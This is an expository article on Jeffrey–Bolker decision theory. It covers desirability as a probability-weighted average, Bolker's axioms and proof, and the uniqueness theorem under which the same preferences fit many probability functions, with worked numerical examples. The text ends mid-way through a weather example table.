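# Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory: preferences over propositions and why they do not fix probabilities

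## Beliefs and desires about the same propositions

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together and how they bear on choice. Its standard form, expected utility theory, represents beliefs with probabilities and desires with utilities. It ranks an uncertain prospect by the average utility of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory is a version of expected utility theory that assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions. A proposition is a way things might be, true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the left path". An agent believes to some degree that it will rain, and she would also find rain more or less welcome. She has beliefs and desires about propositions describing her own actions too.

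The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the idea and its interpretation, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem it rests on. According to the theorem, preferences that meet certain axioms always fit some pair of probability and desirability functions ("desirability" is Jeffrey's word for utility). Usually they fit many such pairs, and much of the dispute about the theory is over how to interpret this.

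### Origins

Jeffrey (1926–2002) came to the subject from the philosophy of probability. He studied with Rudolf Carnap at Chicago, worked on computer design at MIT, and took his doctorate under Carl Hempel at Princeton. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he wrote that he worked on *The Logic of Decision* (1965) from 1960 to 1964, and he credited Bolker and the logician Kurt Gödel with helping him produce it. Gödel had invited him to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for 1963–64, and the philosopher James Joyce writes in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* that Jeffrey completed the manuscript there.

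Bolker's theorem predated Jeffrey's book "and made it possible", as Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), although Bolker published the theorem later. Bolker had been thinking about quantum mechanics, where the expected value of a measured quantity averages in much the way that desirability does, and he wanted theorems about everything that averages like this. His Harvard dissertation dates from April 1965. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) applied it to Jeffrey's model for an audience of philosophers.

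By the time Jeffrey published the second edition in 1983, critics had found cases in which the first edition's advice about choice looked wrong. He amended the advice but kept the underlying account of belief and desire.

### Propositions and the algebra they form

Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. "It rains tomorrow" is the set of worlds in which it rains tomorrow, and it is true if the actual world is in that set. "A and B" is the set of worlds in both A and B, "A or B" is the set of worlds in at least one of them, and "not A" is the set of worlds outside A. Two propositions are incompatible if they cannot both be true, meaning that their sets do not overlap.

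A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not". If "Ann swims" and "Ann gets cramp" belong to it, so do "Ann swims and does not get cramp", "Ann does not swim", and anything else one can build from them with these operations. Every such algebra contains a necessarily true proposition T, since "A or not A" always belongs. It also contains the negation of T, the impossible proposition F. The agent does not rank F, because it cannot be true and so there is nothing to like or dislike about it. Bolker's theorem concerns atomless algebras, in which every possible proposition splits into two more specific possible ones.

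In this setting, as Joyce (2000) puts it in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, an agent prefers A to B if, all things considered, she would rather learn that A is true than that B is. She need not be able to influence whether either is true. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she cannot affect the weather.

An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true. Like a proposition about the weather, it belongs to the algebra and has a probability and a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this the uncomfortable part of the set-up, because the agent seems to view her own options as an outsider would.

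### Desirability as an average

Most propositions can come true in better and worse ways. Jeffrey's central idea is that the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. Take a proposition A and divide it into finitely many incompatible cases A₁, …, Aₙ that between them cover all of A. Write P(Aᵢ | A) for the probability of the case Aᵢ given that A is true. Jeffrey's formula is then

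D(A) = D(A₁)P(A₁ | A) + … + D(Aₙ)P(Aₙ | A).

For two incompatible propositions A and B, neither of them impossible, the formula becomes

D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, borrows the example of a refreshing swim with friends from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 10% chance of cramp if she swims. A swim without cramp is worth 10 to her, and a swim with cramp is worth −20. The desirability of the swim is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

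This number depends on her beliefs as well as her desires. If she comes to think that the chance of cramp is 30%, the desirability of the swim falls from 7 to 1, although she likes swimming and dislikes cramp as much as before. Schwarz likewise observes in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that, in general, the desirability of a disjunction rises when the better of its two alternatives becomes the more likely one.

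The −20 in the example is an average, just like the 7 computed from it and the 10, because Ann may or may not drown if she gets cramp while swimming. If she puts the chance of drowning at 2% given cramp, and values cramp without drowning at −10 and drowning at −510, then the swim with cramp is worth 0.98 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−510) = −20. One could divide the drowning, or the pleasant swim, in the same way, so the 10 and the −20 are no more basic than the 7.

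For this reason, desirability and "expected" desirability are the same quantity here. Other versions of decision theory need both a basic utility for final outcomes and an expected utility for the uncertain prospects that lead to them. In Jeffrey's formula, the cases on the right-hand side are propositions of the same kind as the one on the left, and none of them has to be a final outcome. Jeffrey sometimes presented the theory with a utility for each complete possible world, so that D(A) is the expected utility of the world given A. This is one way to generate numbers that obey the formula, but the formula does not require it.

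The answer also does not depend on how finely one divides the cases. With three cases (no cramp, cramp without drowning, drowning), the probabilities given a swim are 0.9, 0.098 and 0.002, and the average is 9 − 0.98 − 1.02, which is again 7. Joyce calls this property partition invariance and holds that any acceptable theory of rational choice must have it. People deciding whether to swim do not first list everything that could matter to them, so they usually have only a coarse description to work with. If a finer description gave a different answer, they would have no reason to trust the coarse one.

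### Probability times desirability

Desirabilities do not add up. A swim without cramp is worth 10 and a swim with cramp −20, but the swim is worth 7 and not −10. There is a related quantity that does add up, and most of the mathematics of the theory runs on it. Define the value measure v by

v(A) = P(A)D(A).

If A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) is P(A) + P(B). Multiplying both sides of the two-part formula by this sum gives

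v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B).

So v is additive, like a probability, but it can be negative and its total need not be 1. Suppose Ann thinks it 50% likely that she will swim. Swimming without cramp then has probability 0.45 and value 4.5, and swimming with cramp has probability 0.05 and value −1. The values add up to 3.5, and dividing by the probability of the swim, 0.5, gives back its desirability of 7.

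The same calculation applies to T, which covers everything that could happen. If staying ashore has desirability 1 for Ann, its value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the value of T is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4. Since T has probability 1, its desirability is also 4. Learning T would tell Ann nothing new, so its desirability measures how well she expects things to go as matters stand. Learning that she will swim would be good news for her, since 7 is more than 4, and learning that she will stay ashore would be bad news, since 1 is less than 4.

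Rearranging the definition gives D(A) = v(A)/P(A), so desirability is a quotient of two additive measures. The title of Bolker's 1966 paper refers to quotients of this kind. In his talk notes *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) glosses v as "discounted desirability", meaning how good A would be, discounted for how unlikely it is. Broome is more reserved and thinks it best to regard v as a convenient construction. Nobody wants or fears an amount of v as such, but v is useful because sums are easier to handle than weighted averages.

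### Savage's three kinds of object

The best-known rival, at least among economists, is the theory in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which assigns probabilities and basic utilities to different kinds of things, whereas Jeffrey assigns both to propositions. Savage distinguishes states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control; outcomes, which are what finally matters to her; and acts, which are functions assigning an outcome to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. States have probabilities, outcomes have basic utilities, and the agent's preferences are over acts. The utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the state's probability times the utility of the outcome the act yields there. Savage uses the same probability for a state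 whichever act is being evaluated, whereas Jeffrey uses probabilities given the act. The difference matters for a smoker deciding whether to quit. It would be natural to treat her lifespan as the state of the world, but her lifespan depends on whether she smokes. Savage has to redescribe the problem using states that do not depend on her choice, such as her body's propensity to react to smoke, while Jeffrey can use lifespan directly. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), cases like this were Jeffrey's original motive, and he wanted to handle them without any notion of cause.

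### What a representation theorem is for

So far we have taken the numbers as given, but people don't find a 7 in their heads when they think about swimming, so we need to explain what the numbers mean. Decision theorists usually do this with a representation theorem. It starts only from preferences, which are facts of the form "she prefers A to B", and states conditions on them. If an agent's preferences meet the conditions, then there are numbers that describe them. In Jeffrey's case, these are given by a P and a D, connected by his formula, such that she prefers A to B exactly when D(A) is greater than D(B). The numbers can describe her preferences even if she never calculates them.

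Such a theorem normally has a second part, about how many different sets of numbers would represent the preferences equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. Any three numbers in the right order describe this ranking, so the distances between them mean nothing. Suppose she is also indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, Bangkok must lie three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could then be assigned 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5, since these scales differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The features that all the permissible sets of numbers share represent facts about her preferences, and the rest are matters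 of convention.

Preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms fit exactly one probability function, whereas those that satisfy Bolker's typically fit more than one. By the test just given, part of an agent's probabilities would then be a convention too, at least if preferences are the only evidence of what she believes.

### Describing attitudes and choosing acts

Jeffrey's formula constrains how an agent's attitudes fit together, whether they are about sunshine or swimming, but it leaves their content almost entirely open and does not tell anyone what to do. *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* (Hájek 2004) observes that decision theory is not meant to fault someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched.

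Jeffrey compared the framework to logic, which can show that a set of judgements is inconsistent without showing which of them to give up. One of his examples is the motto "death before dishonour". An agent who prefers death to dishonour might seem bound to prefer the absence of dishonour to the absence of death. Jeffrey's counterexample is someone who means to kill himself if dishonoured, with these attitudes:

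| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonoured today, dead tomorrow | 0.33 | 0 |
| Not dishonoured, dead tomorrow | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dishonoured today, alive tomorrow | 0.01 | −100 |
| Not dishonoured, alive tomorrow | 0.33 | 10 |

Death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour about −2.9, so the man prefers death to dishonour. Yet he also prefers being alive tomorrow, at about 6.8, to escaping dishonour, at 5.5. Escaping dishonour has the greater value, 3.63 against 2.3, but desirability is value divided by probability, and escaping dishonour has a probability of 0.66 while being alive has a probability of only 0.34. The two preferences are therefore consistent, which we can establish without asking what the man should do, and it is a fallacy to infer from his preference for death over dishonour that he prefers escaping dishonour to being alive.

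Jeffrey's first edition added a separate rule of choice, which was to make true the available act-proposition with the highest desirability. Philosophers came to call this evidential decision theory because it ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. Causal decision theorists reply that an act can be good news without causing anything good, and that a sensible agent chooses by what her act would bring about.

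One can agree with them on this and still keep the framework. Broome reads it as a theory of valuation, of how good it would be for something to be true, and leaves decisions to another theory. Joyce goes further. He thinks that Jeffrey's system fails as a logic of decision, but that every adequate decision theory, including causal ones, needs its account of rational belief and desire.

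## Bolker's axioms and the theorem they yield

Anyone who uses Jeffrey's framework, whether to guide choices or only to describe attitudes, needs some reason to think that an agent's preferences fit a P and a D. Bolker's theorem gives conditions under which they do. An agent weakly prefers A to B if she prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. The theorem is as follows.

Take a complete atomless Boolean algebra of propositions and remove its impossible member F. Suppose that an agent's weak preference over the remaining propositions is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it satisfies two further axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Then there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that, for all the propositions A and B that she ranks,

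she weakly prefers A to B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

Both measures are additive, and "signed" means that v can be negative. Their quotient v(A)/P(A) is the desirability D(A), which therefore obeys Jeffrey's formula.

### The algebra and the ranking

The word "complete" has two unrelated meanings in the theorem. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of its incompatible members, including infinite collections. One such disjunction is the proposition that a coin first lands heads on an even-numbered toss, which means on toss 2, or toss 4, or toss 6, and so on without end. Closure under "or" alone would guarantee only disjunctions of finitely many of these cases.

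The algebra must also be atomless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this condition with another coin example, in which any way for a proposition to be true can be divided according to how some coin would land if tossed. Both conditions concern which propositions the agent has attitudes about. They are there to make the mathematics work, and nobody would call a person irrational for lacking views about infinitely many coin tosses.

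Preferences are complete if they rank every two propositions in their domain, either one above the other or both equally. This is a demanding requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Jeffrey answered that a rational agent may leave gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without breaking any of the other rules. Bolker's theorem then applies to each way of filling the gaps, and different ways may yield different probabilities and desirabilities.

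Transitivity is less controversial. In the usual argument for it, someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she will be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She now has A again but less money, and someone could take her through the same trades again.

### Averaging

Suppose that A and B are incompatible. Averaging requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers A to "A or B", and "A or B" to B. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Ann, for instance, prefers swimming without cramp to swimming with it, so she must rank swimming, with or without cramp, strictly between the two.

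Bradley (2006) gives the rationale in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*. The agent usually does not know in which way a prospect will come true, but the prospect cannot be better than the way she likes most or worse than the way she likes least. Since A and "not A" together make up T, T must rank between them, so they cannot both be good news. For Ann, T ranks between swimming and staying ashore.

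Averaging resembles the independence axiom in other versions of expected utility theory, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, in which agents rank lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M. Independence requires her to prefer a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions, for any lottery N and any proportions. Letting N be M shows that she must prefer a mixture of L and M to M, and letting N be L shows that she must prefer L to the mixture. So independence implies that mixtures rank between their ingredients, which is roughly what Averaging requires of disjunctions.

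But independence, as Broome points out, implies much more than this and applies to mixtures in any proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions combine in proportion to their probabilities. Ann's swim mixes cramp and no cramp in the ratio 1 to 9, because that is how likely she thinks they are, and the theory has no object that mixes them half and half. Other theories get such objects by introducing gambles, which attach prizes to arbitrary events. An agent may then have to evaluate a gamble that gives her fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss can determine the weather. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered doing without these gambles his theory's main advantage.

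The most natural translation of independence into propositions is that if A is better than B, then "A or C" is better than "B or C" for any C incompatible with both. Jeffrey's agents can violate this condition. Suppose A has desirability 2 and probability 0.1, B has desirability 1 and probability 0.5, and C has desirability 0 and probability 0.3. Then "A or C" has desirability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and "B or C" has desirability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Although A is better than B, "A or C" is worse than "B or C", because if "A or C" is true, C is probably the part that is true. The example is consistent with Averaging, since the desirability of each disjunction lies between those of its two parts.

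### Propositions of probability zero

The strict clause of Averaging excludes propositions of probability zero. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, that A and B are incompatible, and that P(B) = 0. Then B has no weight in the average, so "A or B" is exactly as desirable as A. But Averaging requires "A or B" to be strictly worse than A. So P must be positive for every proposition the agent ranks. Broome notes that, by a similar argument, v can never be infinite.

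This excludes many propositions that seem possible. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it hits a given point is zero, and so is the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses. To apply the theorem, we have to treat such propositions as if they were F. We also have to treat two propositions as the same if they differ only by a case of probability zero, such as "the dart lands inside the circle" and "the dart lands inside the circle or exactly on its edge".

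Bolker defended this in 1967 by saying that we can leave out the propositions to which a person gives probability zero. Broome thinks this may be all right for one person. If several people are to rank the same propositions, however, leaving some out requires that they all give probability zero to the same ones, which is a substantive assumption about their beliefs. Weakening the Averaging axiom would avoid the exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the axiom with weak preference throughout, which allows "A or B" to be exactly as good as A even if B is worse. If B has probability zero, it could then stay in the ranking, but P and v could not determine its place, because v(B)/P(B) would be zero divided by zero.

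### Continuity

Continuity concerns chains of propositions that become steadily broader or narrower. The limit of a broadening chain is the disjunction of its members, and the limit of a narrowing chain is their conjunction. Suppose a chain A₁, A₂, A₃, … has the limit A, A is not F, and the agent ranks A strictly between propositions B and C. Continuity then requires that, from some point onwards, she also ranks every member of the chain strictly between B and C.

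The continuity axiom rules out agents who will not accept even the smallest chance of a disaster. Let Aₙ be the proposition "my flight is safe, or it crashes and a certain coin lands heads n times in a row". As n grows, Aₙ narrows towards "my flight is safe", given that the algebra contains no proposition for endless heads. Suppose an agent prefers a safe flight to staying at home, and a safe flight in first class to both, but prefers staying at home to every Aₙ, however unlikely the crash becomes. She violates continuity, and no finite desirability for the crash would represent her preferences.

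Continuity also makes the measures P and v countably additive, which means that they add up over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions as well as over finite numbers of them. For example, the probability that the first head comes on an even toss is the infinite sum of the probabilities that it comes on toss 2, toss 4 and so on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) states the theorem with a finitely additive P, which requires only that P add up over finite numbers of incompatible propositions. That version is true but weaker than what continuity gives.

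To see why, take a chain Aₙ that narrows towards F, and a proposition C incompatible with every member of the chain. Then "C or Aₙ" narrows towards C, so its desirability must approach that of C. The difference between the two desirabilities is

[v(Aₙ) − D(C)P(Aₙ)] / [P(C) + P(Aₙ)],

so v(Aₙ) − D(C)P(Aₙ) must approach zero. The same goes for some other proposition in place of C with a different desirability. Both can hold only if P(Aₙ) and v(Aₙ) each approach zero, and a finitely additive measure that always behaves like this on chains narrowing towards F is countably additive.

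### Impartiality as a test of equal probability

The axioms so far do not involve probability, and Averaging requires only that a disjunction rank somewhere between its disjuncts. To derive a weighted average, Bolker needs a way to find the weights from the agent's preferences, which Impartiality provides.

Let A and B both have desirability 0, and let C, which is incompatible with both, have desirability 1 and probability 0.2. If A and B each have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the agent is indifferent between them. If B instead has probability 0.3, the desirability of "B or C" falls to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because C accounts for a smaller share of the disjunction's probability. We can therefore test whether she thinks A and B are equally probable by asking only whether she is indifferent between the two disjunctions.

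C must not have the same desirability as A and B, since then both disjunctions would have that desirability too, whatever the probabilities. Any other C will do. If A and B have desirability d and C has desirability c, then

D(A or C) = d + (c − d) × P(C) / [P(A) + P(C)],

and the formula for "B or C" is the same with P(B) in place of P(A). When c differs from d, the two are equal exactly when P(A) = P(B). In the example with P(B) = 0.3, we could replace C with a bad proposition E of desirability −2 and probability 0.1. "A or E" then comes to about −0.67 and "B or E" to −0.5. B now does better, because it dilutes something bad, but the verdict that A and B differ in probability stays the same.

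Impartiality requires this agreement. Suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and that she does not rank equally with them, then she must be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with both. The axiom refers only to preferences. We have just seen that anyone whose desirabilities obey Jeffrey's formula will satisfy it.

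### An agent who satisfies Averaging but not Impartiality

An example of someone who violates Impartiality shows what it adds. If a proposition's desirability x is an ordinary average, then, weighted by probability, the amounts by which its better cases exceed x add up to the same total as the amounts by which its worse cases fall short of x. Bea instead counts every shortfall twice, so for her a proposition has desirability x if the total excess equals twice the total shortfall. She minds disappointments more than she enjoys pleasant surprises, but she still ranks "A or B" between A and B.

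In Bea's world, every case is worth −1, 0 or 1. Four incompatible propositions cover everything that could happen:

| Proposition | Probability of its cases | Desirability for Bea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 worth 1, 0.1 worth −1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 worth 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 worth 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 worth −1 | −1 |

A has desirability 0 because its shortfall of 0.1 counts double and so cancels its excess of 0.2. Bea is therefore indifferent between A and B. When we test them for equal probability with C, "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 0.5, so A and B pass. When we test them with E, "A or E" has desirability −1/3 and "B or E" has −1/2, so they fail, which violates Impartiality. The results differ because the mixed proposition A contains a bad case that weighs heavily in either test, whereas the cases of B count double only when C makes them disappointing by comparison.

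Bea can also have the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous as a counterexample to independence. Many people prefer one million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Suppose that nothing, one million and five million are worth 0, 0.87 and 1 to Bea. She then shares both preferences, because the certain million is worth 0.87 to her and the first gamble about 0.866, while the 10% chance of five million is worth about 0.053 and the 11% chance of one million about 0.051.

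The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that Averaging is not directly inconsistent with Allais's preferences, and Bea shows how someone can combine them. This is impossible if the averages are ordinary weighted averages and each prize is worth the same in every gamble. If winning nothing is worth 0, winning a million is worth a, and winning five million is worth 1, then the preference for the certain million requires 0.11a to be more than 0.1, and the other preference requires it to be less. An agent who satisfies both Averaging and Impartiality can therefore share Allais's preferences only if the value of a prize depends on the gamble it comes from. For example, she might find it worse to win nothing after turning down a certain million.

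### Does the axiom assume what it should prove?

The explanation of Impartiality above relied on Jeffrey's formula. We know that the test detects equal probability because we know that a disjunction's desirability is the probability-weighted average of its parts' desirabilities, which is what the theorem is supposed to derive. Broome calls it unsatisfactory to have to explain an axiom of expected utility theory in this way. Jeffrey acknowledged this circularity in a passage of *The Logic of Decision* that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. He wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it", and that our prior belief in the result we want to deduce justifies it.

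The Encyclopedia argues that any reasonable person will satisfy the axiom. Suppose that you are indifferent between A and B, that C is better than both, and that you are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then you must think A and B equally probable, since otherwise you would prefer the disjunction containing the less probable of A and B, which gives you a better chance of C. If A and B are equally probable, you should be indifferent between the two disjunctions whatever third proposition takes the place of C.

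Bea would not accept this argument. She is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", although she thinks A is more probable than B (0.3 against 0.2). A leaves a lower chance of C than B does, but A also contains some cases just as good as C, and the way she weighs things, these two effects happen to cancel out. The argument assumes that if two propositions are equally desirable, only their probabilities can make a difference when each is combined with a third. Someone who thinks Bea is rational has no reason to grant that, and someone who thinks she is irrational probably thinks so because she does not take ordinary averages.

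Broome replies that Savage's theory has the same problem. Savage also needs to test whether two events are equally probable, and he uses gambles to do it. If an agent prefers one prize to another, we ask whether she cares which of the two events brings the better prize. Savage's fourth postulate requires the answer to be the same for any pair of prizes. Again, the natural explanation of why this tests for equal probability is that the agent weighs the prizes by the events' probabilities. So Impartiality is neither more nor less unsatisfactory than Savage's postulate.

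Bradley agrees that both axioms depend on expected utility theory for their justification. His own system, which includes conditional propositions, relies on the theory much less, and he counts this in its favour. Broome's comparison is a good answer to anyone who prefers Savage's theory for this reason, but it gives no independent reason to accept Impartiality. A critic who accepts the objection could reject both axioms.

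In his 1998 talk notes, Bolker calls Impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" and compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive that postulate from Euclid's other axioms before finding consistent geometries without it. If Impartiality is similar, we can ask what preferences look like without it, and Bolker's method of proof is well suited to that question.

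### How the proof works

Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* (2000), retold the proof for philosophers and named its main device after Jeffrey. Suppose for the moment that we already have P and v. For each number x and each proposition A, define

j(x,A) = xP(A) − v(A).

Since v(A) = P(A)D(A), j(x,A) equals P(A) × [x − D(A)]. If we think of x as a benchmark, j(x,A) is the amount by which A's desirability falls short of it, multiplied by A's probability. It is negative if A is better than the benchmark.

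If we hold x fixed, j is a signed measure, because P and v are both additive. If we hold A fixed, j increases with x and is zero only at x = D(A). In Ann's case, with the benchmark x at 7, swimming without cramp has probability 0.45 and value 4.5, which gives 7 × 0.45 − 4.5 = −1.35. Swimming with cramp has probability 0.05 and value −1, which gives 7 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.35. The sum is zero, so the desirability of the swim is 7.

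These two properties imply Averaging, even if j does not come from any P and v. Let j be any function that has them, and let the desirability D(X) of a proposition X be the benchmark at which j is zero for X. Suppose that A is better than B. At the benchmark D(A), j is zero for A and positive for B, so it is positive for "A or B", whose desirability is therefore below D(A). At the benchmark D(B), j is zero for B and negative for A, so it is negative for "A or B", whose desirability is therefore above D(B).

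Going from preferences to j is harder. Given only an averaging preference, we have to find, for each benchmark, a measure that is positive on all the propositions below it, negative on all those above it, and zero on those level with it. Bolker proved in the 1960s that, with some continuity assumptions, every averaging preference comes from some function j with the two properties. For Bea's preference, j(x,A) is twice the total shortfall of A's cases from x, minus their total excess.

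Such a function carries more information than the preferences do. Multiplying j by a positive function of x leaves its zeros unchanged, so the result represents the same preferences as long as it still increases with x. Bolker left it to decision theorists to say whether the nonzero values of j mean anything.

The next step uses impartiality. Let V be the set of all linear combinations of the measures j(x,·), one for each benchmark x. If j(x,A) = xP(A) − v(A), then each measure is a combination of P and v, so V has at most two dimensions. It has exactly two unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions. Bolker describes the heart of the proof as the claim that a preference is impartial, and so comes from a P and a v, if and only if V is two-dimensional.

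One half of this is easy to show. Suppose that V is two-dimensional, that A and B both have desirability x, and that "A or C" and "B or C" both have a different desirability y. At benchmark x, j is zero for A and for B. At benchmark y, j is zero for "A or C" and for "B or C", and subtracting j(y,C) from each gives the same value for A and B. So the measures for x and y each assign equal values to A and B. These measures are not multiples of each other, since the measure for x is zero at A and the measure for y is not. Because V is two-dimensional, every other measure in it is a combination of these two and also assigns equal values to A and B. If we add any further proposition to both A and B, j agrees on the two disjunctions at every benchmark, so they have the same desirability, as Impartiality requires.

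For the other half, Bolker has to show that Impartiality makes V two-dimensional. He can then choose P and v from V and rescale j into the form xP − v. P must be a measure that is positive for every proposition, and the number of such measures in V determines how many probabilities fit the preferences.

### Preferences in three dimensions

Bea's measures require exactly three dimensions. At benchmarks between 0 and 1, j is 0.4x for both A and B. At benchmarks between −1 and 0, it is 0.4x for A but 0.2x for B. Two measures from the upper range give A and B equal values, while those from the lower range do not, so V needs at least three dimensions. Three are enough because the probabilities of a proposition's cases worth −1, 0 and 1 are sufficient to calculate j at any benchmark.

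Bolker wrote that Averaging alone gives too little structure and that Impartiality leads straight back to the standard theory, but he thought there might be a decision theory between the two. He asked for interesting examples of averaging preferences for which V is three-dimensional, and for an axiom like Impartiality that would guarantee three dimensions, or at least a finite number. Bea's preferences are an example, though V is three-dimensional only because her world has just three levels of desirability. If its cases could be worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, the same habit of counting shortfalls twice would produce a fourth dimension. An axiom of the kind Bolker wanted would have to limit the number of dimensions without limiting how many things an agent can care about.

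## Why the same preferences fit many probabilities

To complete his proof, Bolker has to choose a P and a v from a two-dimensional space of measures, and usually more than one choice works. Two of the resulting probability functions can fit all the agent's preferences even though good weather is more likely than bad under one and less likely under the other. In 1966 Bolker also proved a uniqueness theorem, which describes all the pairs of P and v that fit the preferences.

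### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose that P and v represent an agent's preferences. Suppose also that she is not indifferent between all propositions, since total indifference would fit any probabilities whatever. Then another probability measure P′ and signed measure v′ represent the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP,

where ad − bc is positive, P′ is positive for every proposition she ranks, and P′(T) = 1.

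The new desirability D′ is v′/P′. Dividing both av + bP and cv + dP by P, and remembering that v/P is D, gives

D′ = (aD + b)/(cD + d).

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, the condition P′(T) = 1 makes d equal to 1. Then P′ = P and D′ = aD + b, so only the zero and unit of the desirability scale change. If c is not 0, the probabilities change as well.

It is easy to check that these transformations preserve the ranking. If two propositions have old desirabilities x and y, their new desirabilities differ by

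(ad − bc)(x − y) / [(cx + d)(cy + d)].

Each factor in the denominator is the ratio of a proposition's new probability to its old one, so both factors are positive. Since ad − bc is positive too, the new difference has the same sign as x − y. The new measures are sums of multiples of additive measures, so they are also additive, and D′ therefore obeys Jeffrey's formula.

The theorem also implies that no other pairs represent the same preferences. To see why, suppose we choose a benchmark x inside the agent's range of desirabilities. As in the existence proof, the sign of xP − v shows whether a proposition is below the benchmark, above it or level with it. A rival pair P′ and v′ assigns some number x′ to the same place in the ranking, and x′P′ − v′ must be positive, negative and zero for the same propositions as xP − v. In an atomless algebra, this makes one measure a multiple of the other.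 We can trim a proposition on the positive side until it exactly offsets a given one on the negative side. This happens at the same point under both measures, so all relative sizes are the same under both. Doing this at two benchmarks gives two equations, which we can solve to express P′ and v′ as combinations of P and v.

### One number left free

Two of the four numbers disappear if we give T desirability 0 on every scale, as Broome does. Then v(T) and v′(T) are both 0. The equation for v′ gives v′(T) = b, so b is 0, and the equation for P′ gives P′(T) = d, so d is 1. What remains is

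D′ = aD/(1 + cD) and P′ = P(1 + cD),

with a positive and 1 + cD positive for every proposition the agent ranks.

The number a sets the unit of desirability and does not affect the probabilities. Joyce sets a to 1 + c, so that anything with desirability 1 keeps it. His version fixes both the zero and the unit, which would be enough to determine every reading on a thermometer. But c can still vary, and desirabilities other than 0 and 1 vary with it.

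With a set to 1 for simplicity, the value measure v stays the same, and changing c only changes how each value divides into a probability and a desirability. If c is positive, propositions better than T become more probable and less desirable, while propositions worse than T become less probable and more undesirable. If c is negative, the reverse happens. We can therefore describe a good prospect as likely and fairly pleasant or as unlikely and wonderful, as long as the agent's other probabilities and desirabilities change to match.

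### Good, neutral and bad weather

Suppose an agent divides tomorrow's weather into good, neutral and bad, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and desirabilities 1, 0 and −0.75. Suppose also that she cares only about which of the three occurs, so every part of good weather, such as good weather with a coin landing heads, is as desirable to her as good weather itself, and likewise for the other two. Multiplying each probability by its desirability gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which add up to 0, so the tautology T has desirability 0, as required.

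If c is 0.5, we multiply the probability of good weather by 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and divide its desirability by the same number. For bad weather the number is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Here are the results for this and some other values of c:

| c | P(good) | P(neutral) | P(bad) | D(good) | D(neutral) | D(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
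| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −3 |

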